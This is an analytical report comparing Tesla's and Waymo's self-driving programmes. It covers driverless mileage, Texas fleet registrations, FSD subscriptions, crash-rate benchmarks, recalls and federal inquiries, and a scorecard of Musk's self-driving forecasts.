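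Waymo gives its ride count only as a minimum. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* put it at more than 500,000 a week in August, with a target of one million by the end of the year. Waymo was still using the 500,000 figure in October, so either growth had slowed or the company had not updated it.

### How many years behind

Waymo passed one million driverless miles in January 2023 and 10 million around January 2024. The second date is an estimate based on Waymo's safety data, which show a total of 7.1 million miles at the end of October 2023 and 14.8 million at the end of March 2024. At a steady rate it would have reached 10 million in late December, but its monthly mileage was growing, so it probably got there slightly later.

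| Milestone | Waymo | Tesla | Tesla's lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless rides for the public | October 2020 | January 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| 1 million driverless miles | January 2023 | September 2026 | 3 years 8 months |
| 10 million driverless miles | About January 2024 | December 2026 | 2 years 11 months |
| 230,000 driverless miles a day | Early 2025 | December 2026 | About 1 year 9 months |

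The last row is calculated from Waymo's totals of about 50 million miles at the end of 2024 and 71 million three months later, an average of roughly 230,000 miles a day. IT之家 gave almost exactly the same figure for Tesla's fleet at the start of December 2026.

Tesla's lag behind Waymo shrank at each milestone because Tesla grew faster. Waymo took about a year to go from one million miles to 10 million, while Tesla took three months. Tesla started later, with its own car factory and in states with few requirements for driverless operators. Waymo had to work out how to run a driverless service, and spent part of 2023 waiting for permission to charge passengers in San Francisco.

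Counting miles that Waymo drove with a test driver at the wheel greatly overstates Tesla's lag. Kothari noted that Waymo reported its first 10 million autonomous miles in 2020, after ten years of work. Measured from then, Tesla would be almost seven years behind, but nearly all of those Waymo miles had a test driver. Even without those miles, the comparison does not account for where the cars drove. Waymo's first 10 million miles without a test driver included many in San Francisco, whereas Tesla drove most of its own in Austin, largely on slower roads.

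A lag also compares Tesla with Waymo's past position. If Waymo kept up its spring pace after the end of June, it would have added another 85 million miles by the day Tesla announced its 10 million, bringing Waymo's total to about 355 million.

### Miles per week

苏 reported that Tesla's total was nearly 2 million miles at the end of September. By 2 December it was just over 10 million, an average increase of about 0.9 million a week. Waymo's total rose from about 220 million miles at the end of March to 270 million at the end of June, or roughly 3.8 million a week. On these averages, Waymo was driving a little over four times as far each week.

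Tesla's mileage grew very rapidly, which its average does not show. By early December its cars were covering about 1.6 million miles a week. At that rate they drove 380,000 miles, Tesla's entire driverless total as of July, in about 40 hours. Waymo's spring pace was 2.4 times Tesla's early-December pace, whereas in October Lambert had put the ratio at seven.

Waymo's average has the opposite problem, since it is five months older and may leave out some miles. Waymo says its safety analysis covers more than 270 million miles and includes five metropolitan areas: Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. If the total counts only those five, Waymo's national pace was higher than 3.8 million miles a week.

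If Tesla kept growing by 18% a week, as it did between mid-October and early December, it would match Waymo's spring pace in just over five weeks. But that growth came mainly from adding cars, and Tesla would need more than twice as many on the road by mid-January. It would also need enough passengers, which weekly mileage doesn't measure because cars can add miles by driving empty.

### Cars registered in Texas

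Tesla has overtaken Waymo in the number of vehicles listed for driverless use in Texas. On 10 November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles listed 1,302 vehicles from Tesla and 1,297 from Waymo. Waymo briefly regained the lead, but on 17 November Tesla registered 200 Cybercabs and a Model Y in one batch, which took it to 1,507 against Waymo's 1,321, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). By 4 December Tesla had 1,958 vehicles listed, of which 1,224 were Cybercabs and 734 were Model Ys.

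Registration gives a company permission to use a car, but does not show whether the car is carrying passengers or which city it will work in. Tesla's count of Cybercabs stood at 573 from the end of October until the batch of 200 arrived, and a video from that period showed more than 50 of them in a Dallas car park. Public Cybercab rides in Dallas began days later. Tesla was evidently registering cars ahead of the launch, so the register counts cars before they enter service.

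Riders' sightings give a rough idea of how many registered cars were in service. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, reported that riders had logged 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs registered by late November, or 47%. Tesla had added 285 of those cars in a single day that week, so few riders could have seen them yet. Excluding them raises the share to 63%. Riders will also have missed some working cars, so the sightings set a minimum. Robotaxi Tracker's count also suggests that Tesla had registered more cars than it was running. It put the whole fleet, including Florida and California, at about 1,300 cars, 650 fewer than Tesla had registered in Texas alone.

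The Texas comparison is also unfair to Waymo because five of Tesla's eight driverless markets are in Texas, while most of Waymo's 15 cities are elsewhere.

### Supervised driving in private cars

Tesla's position is much stronger in the private-car market, where it competes mostly with a different set of companies. It had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions at the end of September, 67% more than a year earlier, according to 苏. More than three-quarters of its new cars in North America came with a subscription, up from just over 55% in the second quarter.

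Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) counts customers who paid once, up front, as having "subscriptions", along with those who pay monthly, but leaves out free trials. The total can therefore include someone who bought the package in 2019 and owns an HW3 car that can't run version 15. It also doesn't show how much people use the system. Tesla has delivered more than 10 million cars, so at most about one in six has FSD that somebody paid for.

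Nine European Union countries had approved FSD (Supervised) by October. The Netherlands was first, followed by Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium by July, and then Croatia, Slovenia, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. More than 100,000 customers in the nine countries had driven about 100 million miles using the system, ten times Tesla's driverless total in December. Musk told shareholders on 3 December that he expected EU-wide approval that month and hoped for approval in China as well, 每日经济新闻 reported.

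China is probably the hardest market for Tesla to win. When an analyst said in October that self-driving features seemed to be standard there, Musk conceded that Tesla had not yet established a real technical lead over local carmakers. Tesla charges 64,000 yuan (about $9,000) for its package in China, now sold there as "Tesla Assisted Driving". In February 2025 BYD, the country's largest maker of electric cars, said it would fit its God's Eye system to nearly all its models at no extra charge, including a car that cost 69,800 yuan, little more than Tesla's software. But the cheapest version of God's Eye was mainly for highways, and BYD offered city driving only on versions with more sensors and computing power.

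Other Chinese companies offer supervised driving in cities, and they disagree about sensors much as Tesla and Waymo do. Huawei, which supplies systems to several carmakers, uses lidar. XPeng began dropping it in 2024 and relies mainly on cameras. In December 2025 China approved its first two Level 3 cars for restricted use. Their drivers may stop watching the road on certain highways at limited speeds, which no private Tesla allows.

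Mercedes-Benz had offered a Level 3 system years earlier. Its Drive Pilot let American drivers look away from the road, but only on approved highways and at up to 40 miles an hour. In January 2026 Mercedes put the feature on hold for its updated S-Class and concentrated on a Level 2 system that also drives in cities and is much closer to FSD. The decision suggests that customers will pay more readily for help on most roads than for being able to look away in a traffic jam.

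General Motors, which had closed Cruise's taxi business, sells Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on several hundred thousand miles of mapped roads in North America while a camera checks that they are watching the road. GM plans to let drivers look away on highways from 2028, in a car with lidar.

Nvidia and the British start-up Wayve may cause Tesla more trouble in the long run, because they sell to other carmakers, which then do not need Tesla's fleet or its ten years of development. Nvidia supplied the computer and much of the software for Mercedes's new city system. Wayve, like Tesla, trains a single network to turn sensor data into driving commands, but designs it to work with different manufacturers' cars and sensors. Nissan plans to use Wayve's network, along with lidar, from its 2027 financial year.

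No common test ranks these systems. Tesla counts subscriptions, GM counts mapped miles and BYD counts cars fitted with the equipment, but none of those numbers measures how often a driver has to prevent a crash.

### A false summit?

In August, Waymo warned of a "false summit", a driver-assistance system that seems to need only a little more improvement to become autonomous. The company argues that only a "purpose-built system" can safely reach Level 4, after tests on closed courses and long experience of driving with no human in the car.

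The argument rests on the problems that supervised miles leave out because a driver handles them. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, the owner of a private Tesla takes the wheel and reverses. Tesla may get a useful recording, but the software never has to get the car out, call for help or reassure a passenger. A taxi company meets these problems as soon as it removes the driver. Riders in the first Cybercabs complained of such problems with doors and drop-off points, and years of supervised driving could not have revealed most of them.

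Tesla answers that it has reached driverless operation anyway. Elluswamy said in October that the Cybercab and the Model Y run the same software, which customers would soon receive in version 15. If that software carries passengers for 10 million miles with nobody on board to correct it, Tesla's approach did not stall before reaching driverless operation. Electrek wrote in August that there was "no clear evidence" that Tesla was about to start scaling quickly, and quoted a reader who argued that the fleet would be "exploding" if Tesla were close to autonomy. The registered Texas fleet then grew more than fourfold in three months, which weakens that part of Electrek's case.

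But Elluswamy said Tesla also has to connect customers' cars to its geofences and fleet-management system before they can drive without supervision, so better software alone was not enough. Tesla also removed the human in stages and within limited areas, much as Waymo had after its own years of supervised testing, so the two companies' approaches look more alike at that point.

Tesla's other arguments concern cost and coverage. It has begun inviting some customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990 plus $299 a month. If we assume that a Waymo car costs $50,000 more and that both cars last 300,000 miles, the difference is about 17 cents a mile, or $1.30 for a 7.7-mile Waymo ride. That is an advantage in a business with thin margins, but a passenger who has waited 20 minutes might pay the extra $1.30 to get a car sooner.

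Tesla's manufacturing capacity may matter more than the price. By June its factory had the equipment to build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year. At that rate, it could build as many cars as Waymo had in its December 2025 fleet in about nine days. Tesla cautions that installed capacity is not actual production, and Texas had registered only 1,224 Cybercabs three months after the rides began. Even so, the number of places where Tesla trusts the cars to drive alone will probably limit its service before the supply of cars does.

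Tesla's driverless coverage is still narrow. Its eight areas total about 1,620 square miles, or 0.05% of the country's land, although FSD (Supervised) will attempt most roads in the United States. Detailed maps have held Waymo back less than Musk expected. In late October Waymo announced almost 250 square miles of new territory across five cities within about a week, roughly the same area as the 247 square miles in Tesla's latest Austin expansion.

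These are the main predictions that each side has made about the other's route:

| Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Waymo, 2021: Tesla is not a competitor | Wrong. Both carry driverless passengers in Austin, Tampa and other cities |
| Waymo, 2021: driver assistance will not "magically jump" to full autonomy | Right so far. Tesla went through a supervised taxi service first, and private cars still need a driver |
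| Waymo, 2026: safe driverless service at scale needs more than cameras | Unsettled. Cameras are enough to run a service, but its safety is a separate question |
| Musk, 2019: other companies will all drop lidar | Wrong for the large taxi services, right for XPeng's private cars |
| Musk, 2019: reliance on HD maps will slow a company down | Little sign of it. Waymo serves more cities than Tesla |
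| Musk, 2019: a system that needs a geofence is not real self-driving | Tesla's own taxis fail this test |
| Karpathy, 2019: customers' cars will help Tesla improve faster than its rivals | Plausible. Tesla's driverless mileage grew faster, but it started later and had more cars available |

Waymo has been more accurate about how Tesla would have to develop driverless cars, while Tesla has been more accurate about whether it could do so. Tesla's next step is to let the first customer-owned Model Ys drive unsupervised, but only where Robotaxi already operates, so it will not settle the dispute. A fairer test would be whether a private car can drive unsupervised in a town where Tesla has no taxis, depots or staff.

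Musk said on 3 December that he was 99% confident that driverless operation would work "everywhere on Earth next year". Tesla can recover its own stuck taxis remotely, but Musk said at the same meeting that it would be dangerous to give that ability to everyone who buys a car (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). A Cybercab owner whose car stops in a flooded lane therefore depends on Tesla to move it.

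## What the crash records show

Tesla's growth shows that cars using only cameras can carry passengers, but not whether they crash more or less often than human drivers. To compare the two, researchers divide a fleet's crashes by the miles it has driven and set the result against the rate for human drivers on the same kinds of road. People crash more per mile on city streets than on motorways, and more in dense districts than in quiet ones, so a national average is a poor benchmark for a taxi that works in one city.

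A fair comparison also has to count the same kinds of crash for driverless cars and human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives the example of a car that scrapes its underside while turning into a car park. Until federal reporting rules changed in 2025, a driverless-car company had to report that as a crash. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that cause injury or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report even those. NHTSA estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

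A taxi fleet's crash rate is best compared with the number of vehicles that crash per mile driven, rather than the number of crashes, because one crash can involve several vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A driverless car that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than they did, but measured against one crash in 200 miles it appears to have twice their crash rate. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes, or one per 540,000 miles driven. Those crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, or one per 304,000 miles.

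Finally, the fleet needs enough miles. If crashes of a given kind happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *N* miles is e^(−rN). That chance falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3, so a company that drives *N* miles without such a crash can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/*N*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, three million miles without an injury would give 95% confidence that the injury rate is below one per million miles.

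### Waymo against local drivers

Waymo publishes the fullest comparison with human drivers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas to the end of June 2026. The company takes data on its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records in the same areas. It leaves freeways out of the human benchmark and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

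| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Crashes with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Crashes that injured a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Crashes that injured a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The counts in the first three rows are approximate because they are calculated from Waymo's percentages and its figures for crashes avoided. Although there were only three serious crashes, the reduction is probably at least 85%, even after allowing for chance.

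Waymo's biggest advantage over human drivers is at junctions, where it had 15 injury crashes between vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404. Its smallest advantage is in rear-end crashes, where it had 88 against 169. In some of those, a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo, which the software can do less to prevent.

The result for injuries depends partly on the correction for unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that police miss 32% of human injury crashes, so it raises the human rate by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that the 32% figure, a national estimate, may not fit its cities. It doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbags, so those comparisons may be slightly unfair to Waymo.

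The human benchmark includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars. That is appropriate for estimating how a city's streets would change if Waymo replaced average drivers, but a careful owner of a new car might want a harder test. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's damage and injury claims with those of people driving recent models, and Waymo still had far fewer. The benchmark also cannot be adjusted for time of day, and none of Waymo's five areas gets much snow.

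Waymo's researchers described these methods in three papers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Two of the papers compared Waymo with human drivers, over 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. Peer reviewers have therefore examined the method but not the latest totals. Anyone can recalculate most of the totals, because Waymo publishes its mileage and identifies each crash report it used. Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, said in an update from Waymo (2026) that the consistency across cities supported the conclusions.

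### What IIHS found

IIHS, which insurers fund, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes, which left 736 crashes involving several companies' cars. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same places. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly the reduction Waymo reports.

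IIHS found much more variation between cities. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though Waymo had driven few miles there. Waymo's own figures show a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different types of crash and different periods, and Waymo also adjusts for the districts where its taxis work. Waymo's cars may have a fair number of minor bumps in San Francisco but very few crashes that hurt anyone.

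The study's analysis was independent of Waymo's, but it used mileage that Waymo supplied. The other companies in the study did not publish driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey said that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and that federal data collection was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Even Waymo has driven too few miles for a reliable estimate of its death rate. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million vehicle miles, so a fleet with that average rate would be involved in only a handful of deaths over Waymo's mileage. Waymo's serious-injury record still makes a low death rate likely.

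### Tesla's figures for supervised cars

In November 2025 Tesla published detailed safety figures for FSD (Supervised). Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* reported one major collision per 2.9 million miles with FSD, against one per 505,000 miles for the average American driver. For minor collisions, the rates were one per 986,000 miles and one per 178,000 miles. By the shareholder meeting in December 2026, Tesla was putting the rate of major collisions with FSD at a ninth of the American average, according to Sina Auto's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026).

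A major collision is one in which an airbag or another single-use restraint, such as a belt tensioner, deploys. Tesla counts it against FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact. This is sensible, because otherwise a crash wouldn't count if FSD switched off just before it. But the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers the car into a bad position and the driver takes over but crashes ten seconds later, the crash counts in the federal records but not in Tesla's rate.

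The definition also handles pedestrians badly, because a car can kill someone on foot without setting off its own airbags. Tesla mentions such "non-deployment" incidents when it explains why it did not use the federal database of deaths as its benchmark. The company publishes no injury rates and says this is because it collects its data automatically from cars. It calls airbag deployments "a reliable proxy for collision severity", according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. This proxy is reasonable for people inside the car but much less so for people outside it.

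A larger problem is that Tesla's American average includes crashes that Tesla might not count in its own cars. Tesla divided the miles that all vehicles drive by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where a car had to be towed, and many cars need a tow after a crash that did not set off an airbag. The average for minor collisions is weaker still, because Tesla multiplied the major-collision estimate by the ratio of minor to major collisions among Teslas that people were driving themselves, instead of using crash records.

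According to Waymo's data, human drivers on ordinary streets in its cities have an airbag deploy in their own vehicle about 1.06 times per million miles, or once per 940,000 miles. Tesla's benchmark of one major collision per 505,000 miles is nearly twice that rate, although it includes motorways, where crashes are rarer. Against Waymo's benchmark, Tesla's advantage in 2025 would have been about threefold instead of nearly sixfold. This is only a rough comparison, since Tesla also counts crashes that trigger belt tensioners and the two benchmarks cover different roads.

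Tesla considers its comparison with manually driven Teslas the more direct one. The comparison removes differences between makes of car, but not differences in when people use FSD. An owner who turns FSD off in heavy snow, or takes over at a junction she knows it handles badly, moves her riskiest miles into the manual group.

Most importantly, the figures measure the driver and the software working together. The estimates cited earlier implied that version 14 went about 2,000 miles between critical interventions. If cars with FSD had a major collision every 2.9 million miles, drivers stepped in roughly 1,450 times for each one. Most of those interventions would not have prevented a major collision, but if one in 100 did, the software alone would have had one every 200,000 miles, more often than Tesla's average for human drivers.

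The combined rate is the right one for deciding whether to use FSD while watching the road, but it can't show whether the car would be safe without anyone supervising it.

### More crashes, and more city driving

Critics have used NHTSA's records to argue that FSD is getting worse. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a newsletter strongly critical of Tesla, counted 950 crashes with airbag deployments while Tesla driver assistance was on between January and September 2026, up from about 350 a year earlier. It says crashes grew faster than miles driven.

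At least part of that may come from a change in where people use the system. The share of FSD miles driven on city streets and other non-highway roads, which are harder to drive on, rose from 36% to 42% in a year. Even if FSD's crash rate stayed the same on each kind of road, this shift would raise its overall rate. To tell whether the software also got worse, outsiders would need crash and mileage figures for each version on each kind of road.

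*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reported 236 crashes for July 2026, the most in any month, four of them fatal. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three other fatal crashes. These counts include crashes involving Autopilot, and they don't establish what caused a crash or who was at fault. They include deaths, which Tesla's published rates leave out.

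Tesla has also offered European regulators test results. Tesla's *Article 39* reports that FSD went through more than 230,000 test situations, such as roundabouts and pedestrian crossings, in six European cities without a safety-critical event. By the rule of three, the true rate of such events could be as high as one in 77,000 situations. At that rate, a car that meets ten situations per mile would have one event every 7,700 miles on average. The tests are good evidence that FSD can cope with European junctions under supervision, but they are far too few to justify removing the driver.

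### The first Robotaxi crashes

Robotaxi's early record looked poor. In January 2026 Electrek estimated that the Austin fleet had crashed about once every 55,000 miles. The following month EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) reported a similar rate, based on 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. Commentators compared this with several human figures and got very different answers:

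| Human benchmark | Miles per event | Robotaxi's rate, as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police-reported crashes | 500,000 | 9 |
| Vehicles in police-reported crashes | 304,000 | 5 |
| Minor collisions of average Tesla drivers | 229,000 | 4 |
| All crashes, with an estimate of unreported ones | 200,000 | 3.5 |

The widely circulated ninefold figure makes both mistakes described above. It compares crashed taxis with crashes, and it compares every crash Tesla had to report with only those that people reported to the police. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) also gave the 229,000-mile and 200,000-mile alternatives. The 200,000-mile figure, too, counts crashes rather than vehicles, so correcting it would reduce the multiple to about two.

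Applying IIHS's judgement gives a result even more favourable to Tesla. If only 22% of its 14 crashes were worth reporting to the police, that is about three, or one per 260,000 miles, close to the human rate for vehicles. The true share was probably higher, because Tesla filed its reports after the government had stopped requiring them for the most trivial incidents. With only 14 crashes, the long-run rate for all crashes could plausibly have been anywhere from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000.

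So the early data do not establish that Robotaxis crashed nine times as often as human drivers, and the Robotaxis may not have been much worse than average. But Electrek pointed out that every car that drove those miles had a safety monitor who could intervene. As with private owners, the record reflects the software and a human together. A monitor whose only job is to prevent crashes should have made that record better than average.

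### No injuries in 3.1 million miles

In October 2026 Tesla published its first safety report for the cars without monitors. From 22 January to 18 October they drove 3.1 million miles, and Tesla reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimated that human drivers would have had nine crashes with injuries and four with airbag deployments over that distance, according to DoNews.

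Those estimates look fair. Nine injury crashes in 3.1 million miles is 2.9 per million, a little below Waymo's human benchmark of 3.25 for Austin. Tesla's airbag estimate is well below Waymo's. But the robotaxis kept mostly to slower roads and easier districts, where people also crash less, so a benchmark for the streets they used might be lower.

The rule of three shows what a record of zero can prove. The last two rows of this table use Waymo's serious-injury benchmark for Austin and the national death rate:

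| Event | Expected from human drivers in 3.1 million miles | Chance that they would have none | Highest rate consistent with Tesla's zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injury crash | 9 | 0.01% | A third of the human rate |
| Airbag crash | 4 | 2% | Three-quarters of the human rate |
| Serious-injury crash | 0.5 | 59% | About 6 times the human rate |
| Death | 0.04 | 96% | About 80 times the human rate |

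Taken at face value, the report is strong evidence that Robotaxis injure people less often than human drivers do, but it provides almost no evidence about deaths. Tesla would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its taxis were no deadlier than average. The record also doesn't show that Tesla is safer than Waymo. A fleet with Waymo's injury rate would average two injury crashes in 3.1 million miles, and would have none about one time in eight.

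There is some doubt about the zero. Motorhead found 24 crashes in NHTSA's data that it classed as driverless, all between May and September, and one from August or September sent somebody to hospital. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, which reported eight Cybercab crashes in the two months after the launch, suggests a possible explanation. Four happened during driverless taxi work, at about 5 miles an hour or less, while the two with injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver. If the hospital case happened in one of those tests, Tesla could reasonably leave it out of a report on its taxi service, but nobody has confirmed that it did.

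A single injury in the 3.1 million miles would raise the highest plausible rate from a third of the human rate to about half, which would not change the conclusion much. Using a looser definition of injury or excluding some kinds of trip would matter more.

The mileage is also very recent, because Tesla drove about two-thirds of it in the final six and a half weeks. Tesla has since driven about 7 million more miles on a newer version of the software. If those miles also passed without an injury, they would be much better evidence than the October report.

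Motorhead describes the crashes in August and September as a surge. There were 15, compared with nine from May to July. But Tesla's cumulative driverless mileage roughly quadrupled in those two months, from about half a million miles to nearly 2 million. That works out to about one reported crash per 100,000 miles in August and September, and at best one per 57,000 before August. The counts are too small to be sure that safety improved, but they don't show that it got worse.

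Motorhead also found five Robotaxi crashes, three of them since January 2026, in which a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. The newsletter found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Remote drivers rely on cameras and a data link, so moving a stuck car can create a new hazard. Tesla will face this hazard more often as its fleet grows, unless its cars get stuck less often.

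### Crash reports with the details removed

Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA within days and include a written account of what happened. They can ask the agency to withhold parts that contain confidential business information (Fortune, 2026). In February 2026, EVXL found that all of Tesla's accounts in the database were blacked out, while Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and the delivery-vehicle company Nuro described their crashes in detail.

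Without the account of a crash, outsiders often can't tell whether a taxi turned into a cyclist's path or was waiting at a red light when the cyclist ran into it. They also can't judge which crashes a person would have reported to the police, which was the main step in IIHS's method. EVXL found that Tesla had amended a July 2025 report five months later to add that somebody had gone to hospital with minor injuries. An analyst who used the first version would have counted the crash as one without injuries.

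Tesla has since become somewhat more open about its taxis. In November, Motorhead could draw on written accounts of the remote-driving crashes, but Hill and Parkinson were still raising concerns about redacted records of fatal crashes in private cars.

### Tesla's recalls and federal inquiries

In the United States, a recall is a manufacturer's formal commitment to fix a safety defect. For driving software, the fix is usually an over-the-air update. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with FSD Beta, partly because the software could go straight from a turn-only lane. In December 2023, it recalled just over 2 million cars, nearly every Tesla in the country, because Autopilot's safeguards might not keep drivers attentive. Tesla added more prominent warnings and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored them.

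NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes before that recall. When it closed the investigation in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a role. This was much closer to the NTSB's view of the 2016 crash at Williston than to NHTSA's own finding at the time. NHTSA immediately opened another inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because cars had kept crashing after the update.

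Two other inquiries concern FSD itself. In October 2024 NHTSA began examining crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, after four reported crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it extended the inquiry to about 3.2 million cars and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, after which it can seek a recall. The inquiry bears on Tesla's decision to rely on cameras, because glare affects radar and lidar less.

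In October 2025 the agency opened an investigation of about 2.9 million cars over traffic violations, such as going through red lights and turning into oncoming lanes. The investigation started with 58 reports, and by December the agency had identified about 80 violations.

The newest inquiries concern the taxis. On 3 September 2026, the day Cybercab rides began, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the car. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, many of which assume that a car has a steering wheel, a brake pedal and mirrors. The agency said in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) that it would consider how far Tesla had relied on deciding that some standards did not apply. The audit examines paperwork and test data, so an unfavourable result could restrict the Cybercab even if the car had never injured anyone.

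On 9 October NHTSA began reviewing a petition which alleged that Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries. The agency was still deciding whether to investigate. If the allegation is right, the fault should be easy to reproduce, because the zones and their hours are public.

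### Waymo's recalls and inquiries

Waymo has also had several recalls. In February 2024 it recalled the software in 444 cars after two of them misjudged how a badly towed pickup truck would move and hit it within minutes of each other. That June it recalled 672 cars after one drove into a telephone pole, and in May 2025 it recalled about 1,200 because some had run into gates and chains. The pickup crashes illustrate a risk particular to driverless fleets, in which every car has the same software flaws.

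Waymo has had more trouble with school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arm out. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into a Waymo car that had driven round one. The Austin school district later reported about 20 similar cases, some of them after Waymo had updated its software. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars that December. Fortune (2026) reported in February that federal regulators were still investigating.

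None of those cars hit a child, so the violations do not appear in Waymo's injury statistics. Crash rates measure only harm that has already happened, and a car that illegally passes a school bus every few weeks may hurt no one for years and then kill someone. This is one reason regulators investigate how the cars drive even when a company's overall record is good.

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from 17 miles an hour to less than 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the car should have been going more slowly before the child ran out, given the time of day and the children nearby.

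## A decade of forecasts against results

Musk has made at least three dozen dated forecasts about self-driving since 2013. Anyone can check a forecast once its deadline has passed, whereas establishing a crash rate takes millions of miles of driving.

Scoring the forecasts fairly requires setting the rules in advance. A forecast is met if Tesla delivered what Musk described by the end of the period he named. It also counts as met if the technology was ready and only a regulator prevented delivery. It is partly met if Tesla delivered something narrower, such as a system that needed human supervision when he had promised one that didn't. Goals are labelled separately because missing a goal is a smaller error than missing something Musk called certain.

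Companies use the word "robotaxi" loosely, so judging robotaxi forecasts requires one more rule. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (May 2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed counting only taxis that have no human safety driver, take paying members of the public to destinations they choose, and share ordinary streets with human drivers.

| Made | Forecast | Kind | Deadline | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
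| September 2013 | Cars can do 90% of miles driven | Prediction | September 2016 | Missed. Autopilot was meant only for highways |
| October 2014 | A car "90-percent capable of autopilot", certainly on highways | Prediction | End of 2015 | Partly met. Autosteer arrived in October 2015, for highways and with a driver supervising |
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | Prediction | December 2017 | Missed |
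| October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without a touch | Goal | End of 2017 | Missed |
| April 2017 | Owners can sleep while the car drives | Prediction | About April 2019 | Missed |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | Prediction | End of 2020 | Missed. Tesla had none |
| December 2020 | Level 5 | Prediction | End of 2021 | Missed |
| August 2022 | Self-driving in wide release in the United States | Goal | End of 2022 | Partly met. FSD Beta opened to all North American buyers in November, with a driver supervising |
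| July 2023 | Level 4 or 5 | Prediction | End of 2023 | Missed |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised FSD in Texas and California | Prediction | End of 2025 | Missed. Texas taxis began running without monitors in January 2026, and California's still have drivers |
| October 2024 | Cybercab in production | Prediction | End of 2026 | Met in April 2026, at a very slow rate |
| January 2025 | A paid, unsupervised service in Austin | Prediction | June 2025 | Partly met. It opened on 22 June with a monitor in each car |

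Of these twelve forecasts, Musk met one, partly met three and missed eight. The twelve include nearly all the forecasts he met even in part, so a full list would contain a higher share of misses.

Musk's most accurate forecasts were about what Tesla would build or release. He hedged the Cybercab date, saying he tended to be "a little optimistic with time frames", but met it. In June 2025 he named the day a new car would first drive itself from the factory to its buyer, and Tesla met that date too. The car drove about 15 miles with nobody on board, and Tesla then reinstalled the supervised software. His forecasts that Teslas in general would no longer need human supervision all failed.

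Musk's goal of a cross-country drive turned into a promise to customers. In October 2016 he said he felt "pretty good about this goal", which was a single demonstration. In May 2017 he wrote that the drive was still on for the end of the year and that any car built since October 2016 would be able to do it. In May 2019 he wrote that when Tesla did the drive that year, "everyone with Tesla Full Self-Driving will be able to do it too". The *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records these statements and notes that Tesla did not dispute that it had yet to provide the capability.

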